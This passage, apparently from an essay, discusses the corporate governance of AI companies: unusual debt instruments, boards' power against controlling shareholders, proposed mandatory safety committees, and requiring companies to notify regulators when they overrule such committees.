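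One remedy is to pay employees and suppliers more in cash and less in shares, but a young company has to find the cash. *Amoral Drift* discusses two unusual kinds of debt that could raise it. The company would not have to repay the first kind if it met its social goals. The second would turn into shares if the founders abandoned their mission, diluting everybody else's stake. Few investors are likely to want either on the scale an AI company needs. A board can more easily prepare for a revolt by telling staff in advance what would make it block a release or dismiss a chief executive, which OpenAI's directors had not done in 2023.

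A well-composed board is not much use against a shareholder who can outvote everyone else. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg could replace even a perfectly composed board. A structure that protects directors also does not ensure that they use their power. Gadinis (2026) tells law students that a company's legal form "widens the freedom to choose" but never guarantees the choice.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing company law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. But Wirecard's audit committee existed for months without meeting, so the law would also need to provide the committee with staff and access to information, and protect its members from removal.

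Tallarita thinks good corporate governance can help for a time but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks, and *Amoral Drift* agrees. The public bears much of the harm from an unsafe model and has no vote at any of these companies. A good board can still make a regulator's job easier by keeping honest records and insisting on proper tests. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* recommends that oversight bodies publish their decisions and the company's responses, a lesson drawn from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Publication would be harder for an AI safety committee, because some findings could help attackers. The law could instead require a company to notify its regulator whenever it overrules the committee or removes a member. Even if directors lost an argument with a controlling shareholder, somebody with the power to intervene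 would then know about it.
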